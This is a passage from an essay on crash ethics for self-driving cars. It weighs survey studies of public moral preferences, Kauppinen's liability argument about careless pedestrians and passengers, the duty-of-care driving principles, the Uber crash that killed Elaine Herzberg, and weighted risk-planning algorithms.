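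Adding a third option, to treat both groups equally, changed the results greatly. Among people who had to choose between women and men, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

Bigman and Gray ran a second study, with 843 Americans, because "treat equally" sounds nicer than any option with "kill" in it. They changed the third option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

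That exception matters more for the three-way case than the rest of the study does, because all we know about the crosser is that they were careless. In the first study, equal treatment was the most common answer about lawbreakers too. Under the new wording, a narrow majority wanted the car to favor the law-abiding. Bigman and Gray group lawfulness with personal features such as age and gender, but some of their participants seem to have distinguished who someone is from what they have just done, whether or not that distinction ought to matter.

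In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that considered only the structure of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, over one that also considered personal features. The second car considered several personal features at once, so we can't tell from this result how many participants objected to each one.

In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's paper, the Moral Machine's researchers objected that the wording "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" could just as accurately have been "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people." Even the more neutral wording of the second study had reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The researchers also noted that visitors to the Moral Machine who wanted a car to ignore age could have chosen on other grounds. If millions had done so, the effect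 of age would have disappeared.

They then reported unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after a session, one for each of the nine factors. The midpoint meant that the factor shouldn't count. Among 585,531 users, answers leaned clearly toward sparing humans, more lives, the young and people who cross legally. The midpoint was the most common answer for fitness, gender, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians. It was also the most common answer for social status, although the same users had favored high-status characters in the scenarios.

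The sliders are better evidence than the scenarios because they let users choose equality. But each slider started at the website's estimate of the user's preference, based on their earlier choices. Although more than 99% of users moved at least one slider, they may still have stopped close to where it started, which could explain some of the agreement between the sliders and the scenarios.

Both sides could be right about what people want. Someone might think that cars should ignore age and still save the child when a website makes them choose between a child and a pensioner. The forced choice measures whom that person would save if they had to pick, while Bigman and Gray's question measures whether they want cars to consider age at all. The second question seems more useful for writing a car's rules.

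However, "treat everyone equally" doesn't determine whom a car should hit. A car that ignores age still has to hit someone, so it needs another basis for choosing. In the three-way case, the consequentialist who swerves onto the pavement and the deontologist who brakes in lane could both sincerely pick "treat equally" in the survey.

### The same person on a different day

People usually answer each question in surveys like these only once, which is enough only if they would give the same answer next week. The reply to Bigman and Gray raised the possibility that people's preferences about cars are "fragmented" and "inconsistent" and haven't yet settled. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested for such instability in decisions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

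Their participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognize the questions. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial. Answers split 53–47 on one controversial pair of patients from the larger study. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited 5 years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited 3 years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterward.

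In the larger study, which analyzed 52 people, participants' answers differed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial pairs and at most 1% of the time on the easy ones. Across both studies, the paper reports instability of around 10% to 18% on controversial questions. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to all six questions, while some split their answers to a controversial question evenly.

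Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the controversial pairs, they took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they stuck to it. They also wavered more when the two patients were nearly equal according to the priorities researchers had inferred from the person's other answers. This is what we'd expect if people were changing their minds about close decisions.

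The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers and used it to predict that person's choice in every possible pair of patients. With one kind of model, the predictions for two different people matched on 73% of pairs on average. For the least similar two people, they matched on only half, which is what coin flips would produce. When the researchers fitted separate models to one person's different sessions, the predictions matched on 80% of pairs on average, only slightly more than for two different people.

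Part of that 20% comes from the method, since a model based on 60 answers is imprecise. An imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule scored only 89%. Real people scored well below that, so some of the variation came from the people themselves.

The kidney study used 52 paid volunteers, so its results may not hold for the public or for decisions about cars. But Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of trolley-type dilemmas by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in which 8% to 20% of participants switched between saying that someone should sacrifice a few people to save others and saying that they shouldn't. If judgments about crashes are about as unstable, a single answer to a hard case is a poor record of what a person wants. Many people would find the three-way case hard to decide, so a survey should ask about it several times and record whose answers change.

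In averages, unstable answers can make a population look more divided than it is. Suppose everyone in a country wants the car to spare the younger group, but each person gives the opposite answer 13% of the time. The measured effect of age would then be 0.87 minus 0.13, or 0.74, even though nobody really disagrees. A survey that asks each question once can't distinguish this wavering from a lasting minority view.

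The Moral Machine can't measure how often people change their answers to the same dilemma, because visitors almost never see one twice. The average answers barely changed between the first scenario of a session and the thirteenth, but averages can hold steady while individuals waver, as long as about as many people switch in one direction as in the other.

### Time pressure and point of view

People's answers also change with the conditions in which they answer. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) used pictures adapted from the Moral Machine in which a car must kill either a pedestrian or its passenger. They gave some participants five seconds to answer and others thirty, and asked participants to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer.

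In the first study, 21.5% of people in a hurry chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of people who had time to think. Point of view made a smaller difference, with 22.8% of people who imagined themselves as the pedestrian making that choice and 32.4% of those who imagined themselves as the passenger. A later study put a second passenger in the car, so sparing the pedestrian meant killing two people.

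| Point of view | One passenger, in a hurry | One passenger, with time | Two passengers, in a hurry | Two passengers, with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17.5% | 28.7% | 4.3% | 60.0% |
| Passenger | 23.1% | 42.2% | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| Observer | 23.8% | 38.1% | 26.4% | 42.2% |

*Share of participants who chose to kill the pedestrian.*

The jump from 4.3% to 60.0% is startling, but with 286 people spread over six groups, it's also the sort of number that might shrink in a larger study. (The car in the two-passenger version was heading for a barrier rather than for the pedestrian, but that change made no significant difference when the researchers tested it separately.)

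The comparison between fast and slow answers has another weakness. The researchers excluded people in the thirty-second group who answered in under seven seconds and people in the five-second group who took longer than seven. This removed about a quarter of the first study's participants. The two groups' answers may therefore differ partly because only one group kept the people who like to decide quickly.

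Even so, the direction was the same in every pair of columns in the table, so survey designers have to choose between fast and slow answers. Fast answers might be right for predicting how a human driver would react, but slow answers seem more appropriate for programming a car, because the programmer has months to think.

Point of view is harder to deal with, since most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others. Someone who protects the pedestrian when imagining themselves on foot, and the passenger when imagining themselves in the car, hasn't given a programmer a single ranking to use. A survey could at least ask each person to answer from both positions. Even the seemingly neutral position of an observer doesn't guarantee a more settled judgment.

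Some details that ought to be irrelevant also affected people's choices. In a further experiment with 302 people, Frank and colleagues moved the passenger of a self-driving car from the front seat to the back, and the odds that a participant would choose to kill the pedestrian more than doubled. The researchers suspect that people hold someone in the "driver's" seat partly responsible, even when the car drives itself.

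Their experiment on jaywalking is the most relevant to the three-way case. Participants were slightly less willing to kill a pedestrian who walked out on a red light than one using a crosswalk normally, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The result only just reached statistical significance, so it may not hold up. It seems to conflict with the Moral Machine, where people clearly favored sparing pedestrians who crossed legally.

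The results may differ because the two experiments made different comparisons. The Moral Machine's figure comes from choices between a pedestrian who broke the law and one who didn't, which makes the violation stand out. Frank and colleagues had participants compare a jaywalker with a passenger, but never with a lawful pedestrian. People may care less about fault when choosing between a pedestrian and a passenger than when choosing between two pedestrians. That is how the woman in the first section ended up with a circular ranking. The experiments asked different people, so they can't show that anyone has such a ranking, but a survey that asked the same person about all three pairs could.

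### More realistic scenes

People may judge a crash differently when they feel they are standing in the street than when they look at flat pictures of stick figures. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) put 184 people in virtual reality, where they watched a car head toward an unavoidable crash. Participants saw the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and then said which of two actions was more acceptable.

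In one scene, the car could hit people standing on the road or half as many people on the sidewalk. The researchers estimated that a participant had an 84% chance of preferring to endanger the smaller group. That preference conflicts with the German rule against sacrificing uninvolved people, and it is evidence against the assumption that the public wants cars to stay off the sidewalk at all costs.

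A second study showed simple animations to 368 people online and varied the number of people at risk. Hardly anyone thought the car should swerve when there was one person on the road and one off to the side, but almost everyone did as the number on the road rose to four. People were somewhat less willing to accept a swerve onto a sidewalk than onto another road, but the number of lives mattered more than where the car would go.

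It's unclear which of these results applies to the three-way case. Braking there has twice the expected deaths of swerving onto the pavement, the same ratio as two people to one. But there is only one person on each side, and in the one-against-one animation, people wanted the car to stay on course. The experiments don't show whether people treat doubling one person's risk like doubling the number of people at risk. They also didn't vary whether the people on the road had broken a rule.

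In virtual reality scenes, people's point of view affected their choices mainly when the passengers were likely to die. When the car could avoid pedestrians by swerving into a parked van, almost everyone preferred to endanger the car's passengers. Opinion was nearly even when the only way to avoid the pedestrians was to drive off a cliff, and people who watched from inside the car were much less willing to choose the cliff than those who watched as pedestrians or observers. In a separate scene with children on one side and adults on the other, the observers were among the least confident in their answers.

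Kallioinen and colleagues found that people judged human drivers and self-driving cars in broadly similar ways, but were somewhat keener for self-driving cars to minimize harm. They stress that legal or ethical rules shouldn't be based on answers to simplified dilemmas.

### The averages as a target

Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the Moral Machine's averages as a standard for machines. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave thousands of crash scenarios to 75 configurations of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and computed the same nine effects for each. The score is the distance between the model's effects and the human ones:

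$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (m_i - h_i)^2}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's effect for factor $i$ and $h_i$ is the human effect. The distance from the human averages fell slowly as models grew, by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size.

Takemoto describes this as better alignment with human moral preferences, but says that it refers to an aggregate of mostly Western participants rather than to a universal moral standard. That caution matters because the formula penalizes a model for ignoring age. Such a model would have an age effect of 0, so its distance from the human averages would be at least 0.49 however well it matched them on everything else. Yet Germany's rule 9 requires programs to ignore age, and about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the same when they had the option. The formula also penalizes a model for ignoring social status, which the Moral Machine's own users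 mostly wanted to leave out when they set the sliders.

Nine averages can't preserve the variety of human values, although Takemoto also says that the Moral Machine preserves it by measuring how strongly people favor each factor instead of marking one answer as correct. The two imaginary towns would set the same target for age. A model could match that target perfectly without anyone knowing whether it had copied a view everybody shared or averaged the views of two groups that each thought the other was wrong.

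## Should a careless pedestrian bear more of the risk?

Most people in the Moral Machine spared pedestrians who crossed legally, but their answers don't show why crossing illegally should count against anyone. Someone who says "it was their own fault" about the crosser in the three-way case could mean that the crosser broke the law, failed to take care, deserves to be hurt, or has lost a protection that the others still have. Each claim supports a different rule for the car.

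### Law, fault, desert and liability

A self-driving car can often detect whether a pedestrian is breaking the law, because its sensors can read the signal and locate the person. Under a rule based on legality, the car stays in its lane and the risk falls on whoever lacks the right of way. But this rule treats a toddler, a confused old man and someone texting the same way. Its verdict also varies by country. Great Britain has no general offense of jaywalking, so the same pedestrian might have broken no law in London.

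Being at fault means failing to take care that one could and should have taken. A pedestrian can break the law without being at fault, for example if a truck hides the signal. Fault often settles who should apologize or pay, and that needn't affect where the car goes. A manufacturer could program the car to swerve onto the pavement, where the risk of death is lowest, and a court could make the crosser compensate the bystander afterward. (This works better for a broken leg than for a death.)

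Hardly anyone believes that a pedestrian deserves to die for crossing carelessly. If they did deserve it, the car would have little reason to brake, since a 90% chance of their death would be no worse than a 40% chance. People who say careless pedestrians deserve something probably mean a fine or a bad fright, and deserving either would not justify a 40% chance of death.

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen relies on the claim about lost protection in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* He calls a person *liable* to a harm if they have lost their right not to suffer it through something they did. (This differs from the legal sense of having to pay damages.) For example, prison harms a justly convicted criminal but doesn't wrong him. People can also be liable without deserving harm or even being blameworthy. Since harm to a liable person is still bad, the car must brake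 as hard as it can. But if somebody has to be in danger, leaving the careless pedestrian in danger doesn't wrong them.

| Claim about the crosser | Rule for the car | Three-way case |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the law | Keep the risk on whoever lacks the right of way | Stay in lane, whatever the crosser's excuse |
| Was at fault | Choose a path on other grounds and settle the costs by fault | Swerve onto the pavement, if the aim is fewest deaths |
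| Deserves harm | Count the crosser's death for little or nothing | No strong reason to brake |
| Is liable to harm | Leave unavoidable risk with the crosser, but keep it low | Brake in lane, unless the crosser has a good excuse |

### From self-defense to car crashes

Kauppinen accepts the rule of minimizing harm, with some limits, when every possible victim is innocent. For example, a driver who must hit either one innocent person or three should steer toward the one. He thinks the rule fails when some of the possible victims are responsible for the danger.

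He takes this idea from Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who writes about war and self-defense. Judith Thomson had argued, roughly, that people become liable to defensive harm if they will otherwise violate someone's rights, even if they aren't responsible for what they do. This seems too harsh on a man who has been pushed off a cliff and is about to land on someone, or on a person who flips a bathroom light switch without knowing that a terrorist has wired it to a bomb. On McMahan's *responsibility account*, neither is liable. People become liable when they voluntarily, and without sufficient reason, do something that foreseeably puts others at risk, and it then threatens someone with unjust harm.

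McMahan's most controversial example is the Conscientious Driver. A man keeps his car in good repair and always drives alertly, but a freak event sends the car toward a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to be killed, even though nobody blames him, because he chose an activity that he knew could endanger others. In later work, McMahan added that liability comes in degrees, and a careful driver's is low. Kauppinen infers that if the pedestrian could instead make the car hit a tree, so that the driver would lose a leg and she would lose a finger, she should do that.

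In Kauppinen's central case, Reckless, Tom, Dick and Harry are racing home from a party when they jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck. She can't brake in time, and the only way to miss them is to steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work after lunch. Someone who wanted to minimize harm would hit Sven. Kauppinen thinks that would be wrong, because the runners' recklessness forced the choice on Ricky. He denies that they deserve to die, since they are "just kids having fun", but he doesn't think Sven should bear the consequences.

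He supports this by asking what each of them could do in self-defense. If Ricky steered toward Sven, Sven could use a shield to deflect the truck toward the runners. It doesn't seem that the runners could use one to deflect it toward Sven.

McMahan's account of self-defense doesn't apply directly to the runners, because the threat comes from the truck. Kauppinen replies that the account rests on an idea about fairness that suits accidents even better: people who take a gamble and lose shouldn't pass the loss to someone who didn't gamble. Sven took a small risk by walking beside a road, but even staying at home carries some risk, such as being hit by a meteor.

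In a companion case, Lost Runners, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign onto an open road, reasonably believing that the organizers have closed it to traffic. The driver must again hit either three runners or one man on his way back from lunch, but Kauppinen thinks the driver should now steer toward the one man. The two cases differ in almost nothing except what the runners could have known, so comparing them isolates responsibility well. The comparison won't persuade a consequentialist who would hit the one man in both cases.

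Kauppinen concludes that someone is responsible for a dangerous situation if they meet three conditions:

- They were in a position to know that their action carried a real risk of creating such a situation.
- They could have done something else without unreasonable cost to themselves or others.
- They acted voluntarily.

If an accident is unavoidable and the risk can fall on someone responsible for it, that person is liable to bear it. Anyone who can direct the risk should then normally direct it toward a liable person rather than anyone else. Special obligations can override this, so a driver might not have to steer toward his own reckless child.

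### The case against the passenger

The same reasoning applies to people who ride in self-driving cars. In Kauppinen's example, Jerry's well-maintained car goes out of control through freak circumstances and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. It can either hit her or take Jerry into a ravine. His argument has seven steps:

1. Even a careful user is at least minimally responsible for choosing to do something that could foreseeably put an innocent person in serious danger, unless the alternatives were unreasonably costly.
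2. Anyone who is responsible in this way is liable to harm to some degree.
3. So a careful user is liable, to a low degree, if the danger arises.
4. Someone sunbathing in a park isn't liable to harm from traffic.
5. If the danger must fall on either a liable or a non-liable person, a third party who controls it must direct it toward the liable one, barring catastrophe or special obligations.
6. The programmer is a third party, and should be.
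7. So the programmer must make the car direct the risk, or the larger share of it, toward its user by default.

The sixth step matters because human drivers may be allowed to favor themselves. Many philosophers think it would be too demanding to require a driver to steer into a ravine to save a stranger. A programmer who has no special duty to Jerry or Janey can't use that excuse. Kauppinen also thinks asking users to accept a tiny chance of dying in a rare crash is much less demanding than asking a driver to accept almost certain death.

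Since Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that the car could hold a lottery, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's. Kauppinen argues that an innocent person should share some of the burden when the other person is only slightly liable. The lottery fits awkwardly with the fifth step, because Janey isn't liable at all.

In the three-way case, the crosser is the most liable, the passenger slightly liable and the bystander not liable at all. The pavement is therefore the worst option, despite having the lowest risk of death, and the car should brake. It could also choose randomly between braking and the barrier. If we want the crosser to bear four times the passenger's risk, the car should brake three times out of four. The crosser then has a 30% chance of death and the passenger 7.5%, for a total of 0.375 expected deaths, slightly fewer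 than if the car always brakes. However, the car's behavior would then be inconsistent across identical situations, even though its rule never changed.

The first step is the most disputed. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a user whose car crashes did only what other users do and was "simply unlucky". Kauppinen replies that bad luck can excuse people from blame without removing their liability. He also borrows the philosopher Sven Nyholm's comparison of users to managers, who share responsibility for what their staff do.

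Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree with the other side that users knowingly take part in a practice that endangers others and should bear its costs. But they want all users to share those costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, instead of leaving them with whoever was in the car that crashed. Insurance can spread hospital bills this way, but it can't spread the physical danger once a car is heading for somebody.

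Kauppinen's argument also applies to some passengers better than others. A patient being rushed to the hospital has no reasonable alternative, and people who can't drive because of a disability might not either. A baby in the back seat didn't choose to ride. Someone who takes a driverless taxi because it's less likely to hurt pedestrians than their own driving has arguably done what we'd want a careful person to do. A car that detects only that a seat is occupied can't distinguish these passengers from Jerry.

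People often volunteer to take the risk themselves. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018), 189 people steered a car in virtual reality toward either a group of pedestrians or a chasm. They chose the chasm in 52% of trials when it saved two people and in about 70% when it saved five or more. But they were choosing for themselves, in a simulation that couldn't hurt them, while a manufacturer would be choosing for its customers.

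### What's wrong with minimizing harm?

Bergmann and colleagues cite an example from Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin in which two people carelessly walk into the road in front of a self-driving car. The car can save both by swerving onto the sidewalk and hitting one pedestrian there. If the car minimizes harm, the person on the sidewalk suffers because the other two were careless, which seems unfair.

Participants in the virtual reality study didn't seem troubled by a similar choice. When the car could avoid a group on the road by hitting one person on the sidewalk, they swerved in about 90% of trials. Only 2.6% of participants never drove onto the sidewalk. But the people in the road were motionless figures, and nothing showed they had been careless. Participants may have seen them as more like the lost marathon runners than Tom, Dick and Harry. Bergmann and colleagues call for further studies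 that make the carelessness explicit.

Minimizing harm can penalize people for being careful. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, imagines a car that must swerve into one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a car that minimizes harm hits that rider. Some motorcyclists might then stop wearing helmets so that cars wouldn't target them. Buyers might also avoid a Volvo if other cars were programmed to crash into the safest vehicle available. Hevelke (2016), in *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme*, also treats such perverse incentives as a central problem for cars that minimize injuries.

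On Kauppinen's account, neither motorcyclist is responsible for the dangerous situation, so neither is more liable than the other. Lin mentions the argument that the rider without a helmet acted recklessly and is therefore more deserving of harm, which would reverse the rule. But riding without a helmet mostly endangers the rider, and it did nothing to cause the crash. If the two are equally liable, the choice again depends on harm minimization, and the car hits the rider wearing a helmet.

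So liability protects people like Sven from other people's carelessness, but it doesn't stop cars from putting people at more risk because they took precautions for themselves. To prevent that, a manufacturer would need a separate rule, such as having its cars ignore helmets. Some people would die as a result in the rare crashes where the choice arises, though the rule might save more lives than that if it kept riders from leaving their helmets at home.

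### How much should carelessness count?

In Reckless, three runners are at risk, and Kauppinen still wants the truck to stay away from Sven. If there were thirty runners, each would be as careless as before, so it's hard to see why any of them would be less liable. The total harm would be greater, though. Kauppinen says it can be permissible to harm someone who isn't liable in order to prevent a catastrophe, but he doesn't say how many deaths would be enough.

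One way to make careless pedestrians bear more of the risk is to give their deaths less weight than a bystander's. With one crosser, as in the first section, the car brakes if that weight is under one half. With three careless crossers, each facing a 40% risk, it brakes only if the weight is under one sixth, and with ten, only if it is under one twentieth. Anyone who gives careless people's lives a fixed weight above zero will want the car to swerve into the bystander if the group is large enough. Someone who would never want it to swerve, however many crossers there are, is treating the bystander's right as absolute rather than discounting the crossers' lives.

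Death also seems far out of proportion to a moment's inattention, and no decent court would impose it as a punishment for looking at a phone. Kauppinen can answer that the car isn't punishing anyone, and that the relevant comparison is between the danger to the careless pedestrian and the danger to whoever would bear it instead. In the three-way case, the bystander also faces death.

This answer gets weaker as the harm to the bystander gets smaller. Suppose swerving onto the pavement would, at worst, break the bystander's wrist. It would be callous to leave the crosser with a 40% chance of death to prevent that. Kauppinen could agree, because he holds that the degree of liability limits how much harm is proportionate, and he thinks an innocent pedestrian should give up a finger to save a careful driver's life. But a phone user is more responsible than a careful driver, and he gives no scale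 for deciding how much less harm an innocent person should have to accept for the phone user's sake.

Luck makes the objection harder to dismiss. Many people look at their phones while stepping off a curb, and almost all of them get across safely. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin make a similar point about drivers, most of whom have at some time driven too fast or failed to pay attention. They find it absurd that chance should turn a small mistake into a terrible moral failing. Kauppinen can accept that the unlucky pedestrian is no worse a person than the lucky ones and still hold that only the unlucky one's action has created a danger that somebody must now bear.

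### Children, people with dementia and people running for their lives

A small child who runs into the road isn't in a position to understand the risk, so the child fails Kauppinen's first condition and isn't liable. The same is true of a person whose dementia keeps them from recognizing a road. Someone running from an attacker knows the risk but has no reasonable alternative. Kauppinen says that Tom, Dick and Harry would have been excused if they had been fleeing a terrorist attack.

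In the three-way case, these excuses leave the passenger as the only liable person, so by default the car should now hit the barrier or at least give the passenger the larger share of the risk. The car would have to choose between braking and hitting the barrier based on facts about the crosser's mind and the minutes before the crossing. The German commission doesn't want cars to use some of those facts, such as age and mental condition.

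Kauppinen concedes that present and near-future cars can't tell a reckless pedestrian from an unlucky one, because doing so takes "sophisticated mind-reading capabilities", which he thinks people have and cars lack. As evidence of cars' limits, he cites reports from 2018 that they sometimes struggled to tell a green light from a red one. That example is now out of date, and a car might recognize a phone in someone's hand, but it still can't tell whether the person is reading a joke or calling for help.

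He concludes that any estimate of the lives saved by self-driving cars should also consider that they may save the wrong people. He also concludes that human drivers should perhaps take over where a car is likely to meet many pedestrians, even though this would probably cause more accidents overall.

This puts a lot of trust in human drivers. Kauppinen says that we resent a subway passenger who bumps into us through inattention but not one who loses their balance, and he sees no reason to think such judgments are systematically mistaken. But the Portland study found that more drivers passed black pedestrians than white ones, which is a reason to think they are. A driver with half a second to judge who looks reckless may well rely on the same prejudices.

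Alternatively, a car could use the probability that the crosser was careless. Suppose its makers count a careless crosser's death at a quarter of anyone else's. Braking is then better than swerving onto the pavement only if that probability is above two-thirds. An engineer could program this today, given some estimate of how often people who step out like this have an excuse. But a person who does have an excuse might reasonably object to losing protection because other people who looked similar didn't have one.

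In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem*, the philosopher Roger Crisp discusses a case invented by Jason Millar. A child blocks the entrance to a tunnel, and a self-driving car must either hit the child or hit the tunnel wall and kill its user. Crisp suggests that cars should protect an innocent person in the road rather than the user, but he worries about people who deliberately step out to make a car swerve. If cars can't tell the two apart, he thinks perhaps they should all keep going, and that parents should get even firmer warnings about roads.

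Presuming that people in the road are at fault seems the wrong default unless people commonly step out maliciously to make cars swerve. Children often wander into roads, while anyone who steps out to make a car swerve risks being killed if its software fails. Kauppinen's own reasoning suggests that the car should instead treat people in the road as innocent until it has good evidence that they aren't.

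### Does traffic law already settle the matter?

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, thinks cars can avoid these questions. In work with colleagues at Ford, he argues that traffic law and the courts have already defined what drivers owe one another. In his talk *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, he proposes that this duty determine how safe a self-driving car has to be.

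He and the Ford team set out the full proposal in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022). It starts from the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people. The Uniform Vehicle Code, on which American states base their traffic laws, requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting *any* pedestrian, whatever its other provisions say. A pedestrian who crosses against the signal therefore still has this protection. D'Amato and colleagues add that a car may never breach its duty to one road user to resolve a conflict with another.

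To put this into software, they surround the car with a "duty of care envelope", the smallest distance from other people and objects that counts as reasonable care in the current conditions. Somebody who enters it, or is about to, becomes the "imminent hazard". If the car predicts a collision with that person, it tries the following options in order:

1. Avoid the collision while keeping the proper distance from everyone and obeying the traffic code.
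2. Give up the proper distance from the imminent hazard, but from nobody else.
3. Break the traffic code if that would avoid the collision, still without endangering anybody else, and return to a lawful or safe state afterward.
4. If a collision can't be avoided, brake and steer as hard as possible to make it less severe, again without involving anyone else.

In their example, a pedestrian suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line to avoid the pedestrian. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes, even though it will hit the pedestrian. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that the car should do all it can for a person who breaks the rules, "without dragging anybody else into it."

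In the three-way case, these principles rule out driving onto the pavement because the bystander isn't part of the conflict. It is less clear that they rule out hitting the barrier, since that wouldn't endanger another road user. But D'Amato and colleagues write that the car won't intentionally create a second collision to resolve the first, and a crash with a 30% chance of killing the passenger is hardly a safe state. So the car brakes, as it would on Kauppinen's account. The two views give different answers when the story changes but the risks stay the same.

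| What happened | Fewest expected deaths | Kauppinen | D'Amato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult on a phone stepped out | Pavement | Brake | Brake |
| A small child ran out | Pavement | Barrier | Brake |
| The bystander pushed the crosser | Pavement | Pavement | Brake |

The last row adapts another of Kauppinen's cases, in which two people push someone into a car's path over a perceived insult and the driver should steer toward the pushers. A car that follows the duty-of-care principles doesn't need information about who pushed whom, only about where people are and where they are heading, which its sensors are built to measure. The proposal is therefore far easier to program than Kauppinen's, and it avoids ranking people by worth or conduct.

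But the proposal does less to hold careless people responsible than Gerdes's explanation suggests. He told Stanford HAI that the car tries to resolve the conflict with the person who created it. In the paper by D'Amato and colleagues, anyone about to collide with the car can be the imminent hazard, and the hazard may arise from the car's own failure. If Jerry's car loses control and heads for Janey while she is sunbathing in a park, she seems to become the imminent hazard. Under a literal reading of the principles, the car should then brake and steer as best it can but not enter the ravine, so Janey bears a risk she did nothing to create.

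D'Amato and colleagues say that their approach requires no new laws or "endless philosophical debate," but they rely on a position in that debate to settle a question left open by the law they cite. American courts sometimes excuse a driver who broke the law out of necessity, and in Florida one condition is that the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that this gives some support to acting for the greater good. But they interpret the duty of care strictly, so that the car's decision depends only on whether it will hit someone, not how badly. They defend this with Thomson's view that saving more people doesn't justify violating one person's rights.

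The strict reading also has a drawback when the harms are very unequal. The principles would forbid a car from bumping and bruising a cyclist even to save a child's life. Gerdes defends this partly on practical grounds. He thinks a car can't calculate the least harmful crash, because nobody can reliably predict how other road users will react or how badly an impact will injure someone. That's a strong argument when the estimates are close, as they may be in the three-way case, but not when one person would get a bruise and the other would die.

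### The death of Elaine Herzberg

All these views assume that a collision has become unavoidable. The best-known pedestrian death in a self-driving crash shows how easily calling a pedestrian careless can lead people to assume this too soon.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the city's police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault.

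The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then more than 100 meters away, several times the distance it needed to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for people who cross outside crosswalks.

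When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing hard stops. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was in control. The safety operator, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Kauppinen's account gives no reason to put the risk on Herzberg, even though one could argue that she broke the law and was at fault. Investigators listed her crossing outside the crosswalk and her impairment by drugs as contributing factors. But nobody had to bear the risk, because the car could have slowed down, as the duty of care required.

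Uber's engineers had made a jaywalker more likely to die by designing software that didn't account for jaywalkers. If manufacturers could blame every such crash on the pedestrian, they would have less reason to fix software like this. In the three-way case, we stipulated that the crosser was too close for the car to stop, but in a real crash, investigators should establish why the car couldn't stop before anyone applies a rule about careless pedestrians.

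## How can one person's values be written down for a car?

Someone who thinks a careless pedestrian should bear more of the risk has to tell the car's programmers how much more, because a program can't compare "it was their own fault" with a 20% chance of killing a bystander. Programmers can express such opinions as numerical weights, strict prohibitions, a ranking of priorities, or a ranking that leaves some pairs of options undecided. Each form assumes something different about the person's values, and the choice of form can change where the car goes.

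### Weights and the fault discount

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that uses weights. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each poses to every road user, and follows the path with the lowest weighted score. Risk is probability multiplied by harm, as in Goodall's formula, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner estimates harm from factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, but not age or gender.

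The risk part of the cost is a weighted sum of the average risk to everyone, a measure of how unequally the risk is spread, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. If a person responsible for the danger faces a risk $R$, the planner counts only $(1-r)R$ in the average, where $r$ is the fault discount.

If only average risk matters, braking in the three-way case is better than the pavement once the crosser's death is discounted by more than 50%, so that it counts for less than half of anyone else's, as in the first section. Braking is better than the barrier once the discount passes 25%, because the passenger's risk is 30%.

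| Discount on the crosser's risk | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Pavement, barrier, brake |
| 25% to 50% | Pavement, brake, barrier |
| Above 50% | Brake, pavement, barrier |

Driving on stays worse than braking at any discount below 100%. Geisslinger and colleagues rule out a full discount because the planner would then give no weight to the responsible person.

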